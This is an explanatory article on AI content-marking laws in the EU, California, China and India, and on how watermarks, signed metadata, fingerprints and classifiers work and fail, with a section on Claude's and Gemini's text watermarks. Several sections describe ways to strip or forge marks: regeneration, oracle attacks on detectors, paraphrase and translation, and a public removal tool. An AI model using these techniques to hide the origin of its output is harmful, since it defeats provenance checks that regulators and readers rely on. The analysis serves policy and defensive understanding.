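# AI content marking laws and the technical limits of watermarks

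## How AI-made content is marked and checked

AI content marking means attaching information to text, images, audio or video so that people or software can tell that an AI system made or altered them. A few companies began it voluntarily, and it has since become a legal duty in the European Union, China, India and California, among other places. The laws divide the work among the provider that supplies the AI system, the deployer that uses it to make content, and the platform that distributes the result. If a newspaper makes a picture with Google's image generator and posts it on Instagram, Google is the provider, the newspaper is the deployer and Instagram is the platform. Whether a reader learns that the picture is synthetic may depend on all three.

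Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it was made or changed. A machine-readable mark is a signal in or attached to content that software can read to learn that AI made or altered it. Lawmakers have often used these terms loosely. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) read 49 American and European policy documents and found "watermarking" used variously to mean invisible patterns, those patterns together with metadata, and all methods of tracing content. This matters because the methods fail in different ways, so a rule that suits one can be pointless for another.

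### The techniques

Metadata is information stored with a file, such as the date and camera model that a phone saves with a photograph. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata. With signed metadata, the tool that makes the file also writes a record of its origin. The tool ties the record to a hash (a short code computed from the file's contents) and signs it with a private key. Checking software recomputes the hash and looks up the signer on a list of trusted names, so a change to either the record or the contents shows up. The main industry standard is Content Credentials, run by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, only C2PA meets the description of signed metadata in the EU's code of practice.

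A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the record was true when it was signed. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that the owner of an ordinary desktop computer controls every program on it, so they can make the signing software put a valid signature on a false record. The researchers work at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, and this makes the admission somewhat more credible. A missing record shows almost nothing, because a screenshot creates a new file without it, some platforms delete it on upload, and text pasted into a chat window has nowhere to keep it.

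A watermark is an imperceptible pattern in the content itself, which a matching detector can find. In an image, the pattern consists of slight changes to pixel values. In text, a secret key biases the model's choice among equally suitable words. The pattern remains when the metadata is removed, but detection is statistical and therefore not certain. The detector measures how improbable the pattern would be in unmarked content, and someone has to set the threshold for treating content as marked. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) calls digital signatures and AI watermarks functional opposites. A digital signature should break when someone alters the document, while an AI watermark should remain detectable after considerable alteration, so a surviving watermark is not evidence that the content is intact.

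The strength of a watermark also depends on how much freedom the generator had. Images, audio and video leave plenty of room for a pattern, but computer code and short factual answers leave little. A watermark in text shows only that a model was involved, not that it was the author. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note in *Watermarks Without Verification* that text a person wrote and the model merely edited also carries the mark, a limitation that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, acknowledges.

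Most watermarks hold very little data, often just an identification number. Young and colleagues recommend using that number to look up a copy of the signed record on a server, so that a file's history can be recovered after its metadata has been stripped. The checking software then compares the file's hash with the one in the recovered record. An exact copy passes, and the result is about as trustworthy as the original signature. If the file has been compressed or resized, the hashes don't match and the check gives only a lower-confidence finding. This is a serious limit on a sensible design, because platforms routinely compress uploads.

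With fingerprinting and logging, the provider keeps a record of what its system produced and compares questioned items with that record. Logging stores the content word for word, which suits text. Fingerprinting stores a compact descriptor that barely changes when someone resizes or recompresses an image. Neither method adds anything to the file, so a user has nothing to remove. But two different images can share a fingerprint, and an attacker can deliberately create such a match, so Young and colleagues want a person to inspect any match that matters. If there is no match, that shows only that one company has no record of the item. The databases are expensive, and storing everything users have generated is itself a privacy problem. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) may use these methods as a supplement but cannot rely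 on them alone.

Forensic classifiers can identify AI-made content without a mark or a record. Developers train them on AI-made and human-made examples, and they estimate from style or artefacts which group a new item resembles. They are therefore the fallback for content from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and whose output may never have carried a mark. Young and colleagues speculate that the better proprietary classifiers reach about 95% accuracy on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite tests in which off-the-shelf image classifiers had a precision below 70%, and attacks that cut the share of deepfakes some classifiers caught to under 30%. They think that as classifiers improve, the remaining mistakes do more damage because people trust the tools more. The experts who drafted the European code judged the technique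 too immature to satisfy the law.

A label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as an icon, a caption, or a spoken disclaimer at the start of a recording. Many people call a visible logo on an AI video a watermark, but for legal and practical purposes it works as a label. Labels reach viewers who would never open a checking tool, but they are easy to crop out or fake. Even a correct label indicates only the content's origin, not its accuracy, since an AI-made diagram can be accurate and an unlabeled photograph can have a false caption.

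### Four situations a mark may face

A mark's robustness is how well it can still be detected after ordinary processing of the content or deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Results from one kind of test are weak evidence of how the mark will perform on another.

Ordinary processing can damage a mark unintentionally, such as when a messaging app recompresses a photo or a user crops it or takes a screenshot. Signatories to the European Commission's code must also allow for rotation, mirroring, printing and scanning, and filming a screen with a camera. Cropping and rotation can be harder on a watermark than added noise because they move the pixels, so the detector may look for the pattern in the wrong place. Signed metadata is often lost during processing because the software does not copy it across.

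A casual user wants to remove the mark but has no special skill and will not spend long on it. This person takes a screenshot, tries a free website or asks another chatbot to rephrase the text. Signed metadata and visible labels are very easy to remove in these ways. After OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2, tools for erasing its visible logo were widely available online by October 2025. A good image watermark is most useful against this kind of user, because the pattern survives a screenshot. Text watermarks are weaker. Nemecek and colleagues report that they largely survive light edits but are much harder to detect after paraphrase or translation.

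Someone who understands watermarks and has enough computing power can try to remove one by passing the image through another generative model, which redraws it almost identically but replaces the fine detail that held the pattern. They can also submit the image to the detector repeatedly, changing it slightly each time, until the detector no longer finds the mark. Security researchers call this an oracle attack. Opening a detector to the public also exposes it to this attack, though rate limits and the use of several keys help. Young and colleagues cite attacks that remove nearly every mark with little loss of quality, and they expect sophisticated actors to defeat all of the marking methods.

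A forger may add a misleading mark to pass off a fake as genuine, for instance by signing it with a certificate whose name resembles that of a trusted organisation. Making a real photograph appear fake may be more damaging. Someone can feed the photograph to an AI system, get back a near-identical synthetic version, and publish a detector's correct finding that this version is AI-generated. Copying a watermark from one image to another is also possible, though difficult. Signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to delete. Watermarks are harder to delete, but anyone who has worked out the pattern can forge one.

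### Error rates

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of marked content that it reports as marked, and its false-positive rate is the share of unmarked content that it reports as marked. A stricter threshold lowers both, so a true-positive rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate.

The chance that a flag is right depends partly on how common marked images are. Suppose a collection of 10,000 images includes 1,000 made by AI, 500 of which carry a watermark. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 450 of the marked images and 95 of the 9,500 unmarked ones. Of these 545 flags, 450 (83%) would be right and about one in six would be wrong, even though the detector flags only 1% of unmarked images.

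The detector has found only 45% of the AI-made images. It missed 50 that had a mark and 500 that never had one. (It will also flag about five of the unmarked AI images by mistake, which changes the result very little.) About 545 of the 9,455 images without a flag are still AI-made. That is nearly 6%, compared with 10% of the whole collection, so "no mark found" is only weak evidence that a human made an image.

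When marked images are rarer, a larger share of the flags are wrong. With 100 marked images in the same 10,000, the detector would flag 90 correctly and 99 wrongly. Watermark designers can achieve a false-positive rate well below 1%, because they control both the pattern and the test and can calculate how often the pattern would appear by chance. A forensic classifier offers no such guarantee. But even a watermark detector with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag 10,000 of 100 million unmarked posts. OpenAI built a text watermark but decided against releasing it, and Nemecek and colleagues list this problem of scale among the concerns the company gave in 2024.

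### The chain from generator to viewer

An accurate detector is one part of what a marking law needs. For a viewer to see a label that rests on a mark, the provider must have marked the content, the mark must have survived the journey, the platform's detector must have found it, and the platform must have shown a notice. The share of AI content that viewers see labelled is therefore a product:

share labelled = share marked at generation × share of marks surviving × share detected × share displayed

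Each share is a fraction of the items that passed the previous step. Suppose the shares are 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6 (invented figures). Of 1,000 AI-made images, 800 carry a mark at the start, 560 still have it on arrival, the detector finds the mark in 504, and about 302 appear with a label. The system labels only about 30% of the images it should, even though each share is at least 0.6.

A perfect detector would raise the total from 30% to 34%. If the platform instead displayed a label for every mark it found, the total would reach 50%. No improvement after the marking step would help identify images that were never marked, which is why open-weight models are such a problem for these laws.

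Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the files that carried standard provenance signals. That figure combines whether the signal survived, whether the platform detected it and whether it displayed a label, and it excludes files that were unmarked at the start. In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms and found correct labels on 169, or 33%. The two audits used different tools and platforms, so the gap between their results does not measure progress.

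Real labelling rates can also exceed what the chain predicts, because creators sometimes declare AI use themselves. The chain does not cover false labels, which come from false positives and forgery.

### The laws

Providers' marking duties apply at the start of the chain, and platforms' duties apply to the rest. The table lists whom each law binds and when its duties begin. In the EU the duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing on the summer's amendments. The California dates come from Young and colleagues, who reported them in January 2026, while the legislature was still working on amendments.

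| Law | Who must comply | From |
|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative AI systems | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) |
| | Deployers who publish deepfakes or certain text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| California: AI Transparency Act | Providers of generative AI systems | August 2026 |
| | Large online platforms, and sites that host generative AI systems | January 2027 |
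| | Makers of cameras and other capture devices | 1 January 2028 |
| China: labelling measures of 2025 | Providers, platforms, and users who post AI-made content | 1 September 2025 |
| India: amended Information Technology Rules | Services that offer tools for making synthetic content, and large social media platforms | 20 February 2026 |

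## The European Union's duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Feasibility depends on the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The last of these causes most of the difficulty, because it determines how weak a mark can be and still be lawful.

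The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are the fullest official interpretation of the paragraph. They were published on 20 July, thirteen days before the duty began. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national regulators to use the guidelines as their primary reference.

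### Who must mark, and from when

Under the Act, a company that has others develop its AI system is still the provider if it offers the system under its own name, whether or not it charges. A firm that retrains another company's generator and offers it under its own brand also becomes a provider. The duty covers a company outside the EU if it offers its system in the EU or if people in the EU use the output, though the Commission would not apply the duty because of incidental or unauthorised use alone. The duty applies to AI systems, not to models on their own, which matters most for open-weight releases.

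The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends the deadline for generators already on the market to 2 December, but only for the marking and detection duty. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). A company with a chatbot launched in 2025 therefore had to inform users from August that they were talking to an AI, but it could leave the chatbot's text unmarked until December. Nobody has to mark output from before 2 August retroactively. The duty has been enforceable for older systems only since the start of December 2026, so regulators have had hardly any time to build a case.

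A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000. When setting the fine, authorities consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and how far the company cooperated.

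The Commission's AI Office supervises a system when one company supplies both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale meet EU rules, supervise most other generators, and anyone may file a complaint. National arrangements vary, and Ireland assigns the work to existing sectoral regulators, according to *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a briefing from the Irish law firm William Fry.

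### "Machine-readable" and "detectable"

The European Commission interprets "machine-readable" to mean that software can extract the mark easily and without human help. A visible caption therefore does not qualify, though a provider may add one. Providers can choose among watermarks, metadata, fingerprints, logs and other techniques. They do not have to record a file's full history, and the Commission warns them against using marks to process information about the person who made the content.

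The word "detectable" adds a separate obligation. A provider that marked every image but offered no way to check the marks would break the law, and the check has to return a result that people can read. Under Article 50(5), people must get this information at the latest when they are first exposed to the content. The Commission treats "first exposure" as the moment when someone decides to verify a piece of content and opens the detector, so a provider complies even if people who scroll past a picture never learn that it is synthetic. This reading is practical because providers don't control the sites where their users post, but it reduces the duty to making a check possible.

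People who do not check content for marks depend on others to label it. Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes, along with AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Individuals acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, and the Commission's examples include people who post deepfakes on social media. Platforms that only carry other people's content are neither providers nor deployers, so they do not break the AI Act by deleting signed metadata on upload. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks, and very large platforms have separate duties to manage systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

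### What the duty leaves out

Article 50(2) exempts systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material. It also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing or prosecuting crime. The guidelines classify correcting grammar, reducing noise, removing red-eye, blurring faces and colouring a black-and-white photograph as minor changes. They do not classify as minor summarising a text, swapping a face, changing someone's skin colour, or deleting a person from a picture in a way that changes its meaning.

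AI translation is exempt from the marking duty, so an AI-written article can lawfully end up unmarked. Suppose a chatbot writes an English article with a watermark in its choice of words, and someone translates it into French with another company's tool. Every word is now different, so the watermark may well be gone, and the company behind the translation tool has no duty to add a new one.

The European Commission also excludes material that is not meant for human readers or is too minor to matter. This covers source code and its comments, single words, image captions, messages between machines, and intermediate versions in film or game production, where only the final output needs a mark. Video games and virtual reality need no marks if marking is technically infeasible, nobody records the content, and players know it is synthetic.

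A more doubtful exemption covers strictly technical business output, such as engineering designs, if only a limited group of staff will see it and the provider has safeguards against leaks. Article 50(2) does not contain this exemption. The Commission infers it from the principle of proportionality, but its interpretation is not binding, so a company that relies on the exemption risks a court rejecting it.

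### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, turns the article into measures that a company can carry out. According to the Commission, six independent experts wrote it over three rounds of consultation with more than 187 participants. Signing is voluntary, but it has some legal value because the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have judged the Code adequate. Regulators will concentrate on whether a signatory has carried out the measures, and they may count that in its favour when they set a fine. Signing does not give immunity, since under the Code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

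For images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF, signatories must apply two layers of marking: signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply or web page text, needs only a watermark because it has nowhere to keep metadata. A single layer is also enough for a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, if users cannot export what it generates. Text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no mark, because the drafters thought watermarks could not reach basic reliability below that length. This exempts most comments, product reviews and short posts.

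Signatories must try to keep any metadata in files that users upload, forbid users in their terms of use from removing metadata, and not sell or advertise tools that remove marks. They concede that they cannot guarantee what happens to the content afterwards.

Each signatory must also offer a free detector that covers every type of mark it uses. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the service costs a lot to run, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers never pay. The detector must show, as far as feasible, whether its answer comes from metadata or a watermark. On request, it must supply a signed, dated record with a hash of the file, which a reporter could keep as evidence. The company must delete the submitted file immediately after the check.

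Because detection is less reliable for free-form text, the drafters made an exception that lets a company limit its text detector to verified experts until the technology improves. Caution about misleading results is reasonable, but the exception leaves an ordinary reader of an AI-written article without metadata or a detector to check it with. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, which require the means of detection to be available to the people who may see the content.

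A detector normally recognises only the watermarks of the company that built it, so someone with a suspicious picture might have to try several. This is slow and makes a false positive more likely. If 20 detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly flags an unmarked picture is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Signatories must therefore make their detection mechanisms work together by 2 February 2027. They can use a common access method that routes a query to the right detector, or place a publicly readable "signpost" in the content to show which detector to use. They can also join a shared detector or find another arrangement that works comparably well. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Freshfields, the second draft required a publicly readable watermark in audio, images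 and video. The final version made this one option among several but strengthened the general duty of interoperability.

### Four criteria without a pass mark

The Act does not define "effective", "interoperable", "robust" or "reliable", but the Commission's guidelines do. A solution is effective if it detects the provider's marks and lets people tell that provider's output from other content. It is reliable if it does this accurately under normal conditions, robust if it still does so after alteration or attack, and interoperable if detection works across different companies' systems. Under the Code, signatories show reliability by measuring error rates on their own marked output and on other content, using samples that vary in length, size and subject. The Code sets no metric for effectiveness, and a company need only judge whether people can access and understand the detection results.

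Some months before the Code appeared, Souverain (2025) interpreted the four criteria differently in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, which tried to match them to the tests that researchers already run on text watermarks. In this reading, reliability means that a statistical test can detect the mark, and robustness means that an attacker can neither erase nor imitate it. Effectiveness covers the quality of the model's writing and the ease of putting the watermark into service. A watermark that made a chatbot's prose noticeably worse would therefore be less effective in Souverain's reading, whereas the Code's test does not consider the quality of the prose.

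Souverain compared the main families of text watermark and concluded that none yet satisfied all four standards. The conclusion is a little weaker than it sounds, because the comparison left out interoperability for lack of evidence. But the trade-off Souverain describes among the other criteria is real. Many text watermarks use a secret key and the few preceding tokens to choose which words to favour next. If the scheme looks back at only one token, an attacker who collects enough output can work out the pattern and forge the watermark. Looking back further makes the pattern harder to learn, but each edit then does more damage, because it disturbs every later choice that depended on the changed word.

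If a watermarking scheme looks back *h* tokens and an editor replaces a share *r* of all tokens at random, a token keeps its signal only if it and the *h* tokens before it all survive, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)^(*h* + 1). When the editor replaces one token in five, 64% of the tokens keep their signal if *h* is 1, but only 33% do if *h* is 4. A provider that looks back further to make its watermark harder to forge therefore also makes it easier to remove, and the Act does not rank either kind of resistance above the other.

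The law requires marking to work only as far as is "technically feasible". The European Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a small company cannot plead its own lack of resources, although it can point to the cost of a technique. No provider has to use a method that is not yet on the market. The state of the art means consolidated findings that the field accepts as good practice, not the latest experiment, so the standard rises as better methods become established. If no established watermark survives a certain treatment, a provider whose watermark fails it has probably not broken the law.

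The Code sets no numerical performance threshold either. Until the AI Office endorses common benchmarks, signatories test their marks against internal benchmarks and industry best practice, document the results and let the authorities review them. They may bring in outside experts but don't have to. The draft was stricter for companies that preferred other techniques to the Code's combination of marks. HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (March 2026), a law firm's note, described a requirement that these companies show at least equivalent performance on independently verified benchmarks. The final text accepts documented internal testing for now.

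Signatories also have to meet the criteria for all their marks together, not for each one separately. This makes sense because the two layers are meant to back each other up, but a combined score can hide a weakness. Suppose the metadata survives a mixture of treatments in 60% of a company's images and the watermark survives in 50%. If the two survive independently, at least one is left in 80% of the images (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). For a screenshot, which never carries over the metadata, the true figure is 50% at best.

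### Ordinary processing and deliberate attack

The robustness measure begins with a commitment to keep marks working, as far as feasible, through both common alterations and adversarial attacks. The detailed commitments that follow are very different for the two.

Signatories must ensure that their marks are robust to "typical processing operations". For pictures and sound, these include added noise, filtering, recompression, screenshots, cropping, resizing, changes in pitch or speed, and playing a recording aloud and recording it again. For text, they include substituted words, inserted characters, lookalike letters from other alphabets, paraphrasing, and machine translation into another language and back.

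For deliberate attacks, such as copying a mark, removing it or regenerating the content, signatories must ensure only that someone assesses how well the marks resist. Each company selects the attacks it considers plausible. Under this wording, a company whose assessment found that its watermark was easy to remove would still meet the commitment. A regulator could argue that the opening promise also covers attacks, but the company would then point to the words about feasibility.

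Signatories measure resistance to attacks by whether their tools can verify a mark's integrity, meaning whether someone has tampered with it to misrepresent where the content came from. This measure suits forgery but makes little sense for removal, because a successful removal leaves no mark to verify.

The drafters sorted the operations by technique rather than motive. Paraphrasing and translating text into another language and back are what a student or a spammer would do to remove a watermark, yet they count as typical processing and so fall under the strict commitment. Souverain cites research in which both weakened the watermark that Google DeepMind developed for Gemini's text. Regeneration, in which another model redraws an image, is among the most damaging treatments for image watermarks, but it needs only an assessment. The Code's firmest wording thus applies to text, where watermarking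 is weakest, so what the commitment requires there will probably depend mostly on the "technically feasible" condition.

The softer rule for attacks is defensible. If sophisticated actors can defeat every method of marking, as Young and colleagues expect, a binding promise of resistance could have put all providers in breach on the first day. A frank assessment of how well marks resist attack is more useful than a guarantee nobody can keep, provided that someone outside the company sees it. Authorities can ask for the documentation, but the Code does not explicitly require companies to publish the results.

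### What a regulator could prove

An unmarked synthetic image found online is poor evidence against a provider, because the provider can reply that a platform or user removed the marks or that another system made the image. A market surveillance authority will get better evidence from output it generates itself, and signatories have agreed to give authorities documentation and access to their marking and detection tools on reasoned request. How much the authority can establish this way depends on the marking measure being checked.

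| Duty under the Code | What an authority could check | Where the provider has room to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata on files | Generate files and read them with open tools | Very little: the signed record is there or it is missing |
| Watermark on media and longer text | Run the provider's detector on fresh output | How many misses amount to a breach |
| Free detector for every mark | Try to use it | Whether limits on access to the text detector are justified |
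| Interoperable detection, from 2 February 2027 | See whether a query reaches the right detector | Whether an alternative arrangement is "comparable" |
| Robustness to typical processing | Process a sample and repeat the detection test | What is feasible, and how severe the test should be |
| Assessment of deliberate attacks | Ask for the assessment | Which attacks were plausible |
| Effectiveness | See whether people understand the results | Almost everything, since there is no metric |

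The first and third rows would be the easiest cases to prove. If a new image generator produces files with no metadata, or its maker offers no detector, an official can establish the breach in an afternoon.

Robustness is much harder to judge. An authority might generate 1,000 images and find the watermark in 990, then crop and recompress them all and find it in 600. The Code gives no figure to compare with that 60%, and no standard for how much to crop or compress. The best evidence would probably be a competitor's watermark. If one based on an established method survived the same treatment in 950 images, the provider would find it difficult to argue that nothing better was feasible. The provider's own records might also help, since a company that had documented 95% survival under those settings would have to explain the gap.

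For deliberate attacks, the authority can show that an assessment is missing or ignores an obvious method of attack, such as regeneration. The authority would struggle to win a case by arguing that the attack worked.

### Symbolic compliance and the list of signatories

In 2025 Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday warned that watermarking could become "symbolic compliance", satisfying a rule without giving anyone effective oversight. Their concern has some basis in the Code. Companies test themselves, choose their own benchmarks and decide which attacks to consider, and the Code states no threshold that their results must meet.

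The European Commission's Code opens by acknowledging that in most cases no single technique meets the four requirements, and that only a combination can, as far as is feasible. It sets no thresholds yet, and relies on internal tests until recognised benchmarks exist. The AI Office is due to review the Code at least every two years, and a task force of signatories is supposed to work on better methods. Industry wanted less demanding rules. Clifford Chance's *Making AI transparency work* (May 2026) questioned whether compulsory invisible watermarks were feasible and proportionate, given the immature methods and the computing costs. Given such objections, requiring a watermark is a substantial demand. The criticism that the Code is symbolic is fairer when it concerns the quality of marking, and whether it holds will depend on how soon the benchmarks arrive and who writes them.

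About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). By 18 November the total was 266, with 103 signing the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, including 56 that signed both. Signatories to the provider section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image-model company Black Forest Labs. Many others are small consultancies, and companies that only sell marking or detection tools can also sign, so not all 103 make AI generators.

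Elon Musk's xAI, the image generator Midjourney, Amazon, Apple, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the November list. The Code is still open for signature, so their absence does not show that they refused to sign. Companies that do not sign have the same duty under the Act but must prove compliance in their own way. The Commission expects them to compare their measures with the Code's and explain the differences. It also expects that they will receive more requests for information and for access to their systems.

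## Text: the watermark in Claude's and Gemini's writing

The EU's Code of Practice relies on a watermark alone for a chatbot's replies. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. Anthropic began watermarking Claude's in August 2026, and OpenAI announced a text watermark in October. All three companies hide the watermark in the model's choice of words.

### Where the pattern hides

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A separate program, the sampler, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. After "The hotel was small but", the words "clean", "comfortable" and "charming" might all have a fair chance, while after "The capital of France is", almost all the probability goes to "Paris".

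A watermark replaces the random number that the sampler uses to choose each token with one calculated from a secret key and the few tokens before it. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can recalculate them at every position in a text, without the model or the prompt, and check whether the words match the numbers more often than they would by chance. Where the model had only one sensible word, the key could not affect the choice, so that position gives no evidence.

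### The green-list test

The green-list method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, uses a key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before generating each token. It then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, which makes the model somewhat more likely to choose one. Because the lists change with each token, the method does not favour any particular word throughout the text.

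The detector rebuilds the lists and counts. If a passage has T tokens, G of them green, and g is the share of green tokens that chance would produce, the test statistic is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Suppose g is 0.5 and 60% of the tokens in a passage are green. A 200-token passage then has 120 green tokens, 20 more than expected by chance. The typical fluctuation is about 7.1, so z is 2.8. At 400 tokens, the surplus is 40 and the typical fluctuation is 10, so z is 4.0.

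At a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is a z of about 2.3, so the detector would flag both passages. (About one unmarked passage in 32,000 reaches a z of 4.0 by chance.) If editing cuts the green share to 55%, z falls to 1.4 at 200 tokens and 2.0 at 400, and the detector flags neither passage. Halving the surplus of green tokens quadruples the length needed for detection. A passage with 60% green tokens reaches the 1% threshold after about 135 tokens, and one with 55% after about 540.

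Each edit also spoils later choices that depend on the edited token. Replacing 29% of the tokens at random therefore halves the surplus if each choice depends on the previous token, and replacing 13% halves it if each choice depends on the previous four.

### The tournament in SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024, and Gemini and Claude both use versions of it. It changes only how each token is drawn, not the scores the model assigns to possible tokens. *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the Oxford research group blog Blopig, describes the sampler as follows.

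The key and the last few tokens determine a set of scores for every token in the vocabulary, one for each round of a tournament. Each score is 0 or 1, as if decided by a coin toss. The sampler draws candidate tokens using the model's ordinary probabilities, two for a one-round tournament, four for two rounds and sixteen for four. In each round, it pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher score for that round, breaking ties at random. The last token left goes into the text.

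A single round adds a signal only when the two candidates are different words. The winner then has a 75% chance of scoring 1, instead of 50%, because only one of the two candidates needs to score 1. The expected share of 1s is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 × the chance that the candidates differ. When the model is split evenly between two words, that chance is 50% and the share is 62.5%. When one word has a probability of 95% and another 5%, the candidates differ only 9.5% of the time and the share is 52.4%. More rounds add more evidence, but that evidence also depends on the model having a real choice.

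To check a passage, the detector recalculates the scores and averages them. In unmarked text the average is close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of √(1/(4mn)) for m rounds and n tokens. With four rounds and 200 tokens, that is about 0.018, so an average above roughly 0.54 would pass a 1% threshold. Google's published tools also include a trained detector that weighs the evidence more precisely, and they classify text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain.

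### Schemes that distort the choice of words and schemes that do not

The green-list method distorts the model's writing by making some words more likely than they would otherwise be. The effect is usually small, but researchers can measure it as a rise in perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to another language model.

The tournament can avoid this. In the example with probabilities of 95% and 5%, the rarer word wins 9.75% of the time if it scores 1 and the common word scores 0, and 0.25% of the time if the scores are reversed. If the two words tie, the rarer one wins 5% of the time. Averaged over all the scores the key could give, the rarer word is chosen 5% of the time, which is the probability the model gave it. SynthID-Text also has a setting that distorts the probabilities but gives a stronger signal.

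The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed an earlier non-distorting method in 2022, while at OpenAI. It uses the key to give each token a number *u* between 0 and 1, and picks the token with the highest *u*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the token's probability. This draws every token exactly as often as ordinary sampling would. The detector adds up −log(1 − *u*) over the passage, which averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text.

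The guarantee covers only a single response. With a fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike, which could matter to a researcher who generates hundreds of candidate answers and wants variety.

### What Anthropic marks

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text by default and that users could not turn the watermark off. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a company post of 14 August, describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text that changes only the source of the randomness. Anthropic has not published the settings. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit it to the EU.

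Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the covered models, which by December 2026 ran from the current Claude Fable 5.2 back to Opus 3. The watermark is in text from the Claude apps, the API and Claude Code, and from supported models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Files such as PNG and JPEG images get Content Credentials instead.

Six older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) come with a warning that their output may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature, top_p or top_k. Temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens, and the other two limit which tokens it can choose from. Developers adjust these settings for ordinary reasons, so some Claude text may go unmarked even when no one is trying to evade the rules.

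Anthropic also warns that it may not find the watermark in text that is very short or has been heavily edited, paraphrased, translated or mixed into other writing. Code carries less of the watermark than prose because changing one term often breaks a program, though comments leave some room for it. In some respects Anthropic goes further than the law requires, since Claude's translations carry the watermark even though the Commission's guidelines exempt AI translation. The guidelines also exclude code comments.

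### Who can check

In August Anthropic said it would soon offer a detection service. In December the service was still in private preview, and organisations had to apply for access. Eligible applicants include regulators, law enforcement, media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses that must check their own Claude output can also get access. Anyone can use the company's free checker for Content Credentials, but it reads files and cannot test a pasted paragraph.

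The Code of Practice allows this restriction, which also makes an oracle attack harder. But most people cannot test a text at all, as Stellman (2026) wrote in November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. A university can apply for access to the detector, but a student it accuses of using Claude has no obvious way to run the same check.

### The public reaction

Thousands of people argued online after the August announcement, and the business press reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions. Critics told Anthropic that the watermark spoiled Claude's writing, especially its code, and that it secretly identified users. Some called it useless because anyone could remove it, while others called it inescapable.

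A developer, Guillaume Meyer, released a tool that he said would strip the mark. Nemecek and colleagues report that it received more than 10,000 stars, a form of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that Meyer said he was motivated by dislike of how Claude does watermarking, not by a wish to help fraudsters.

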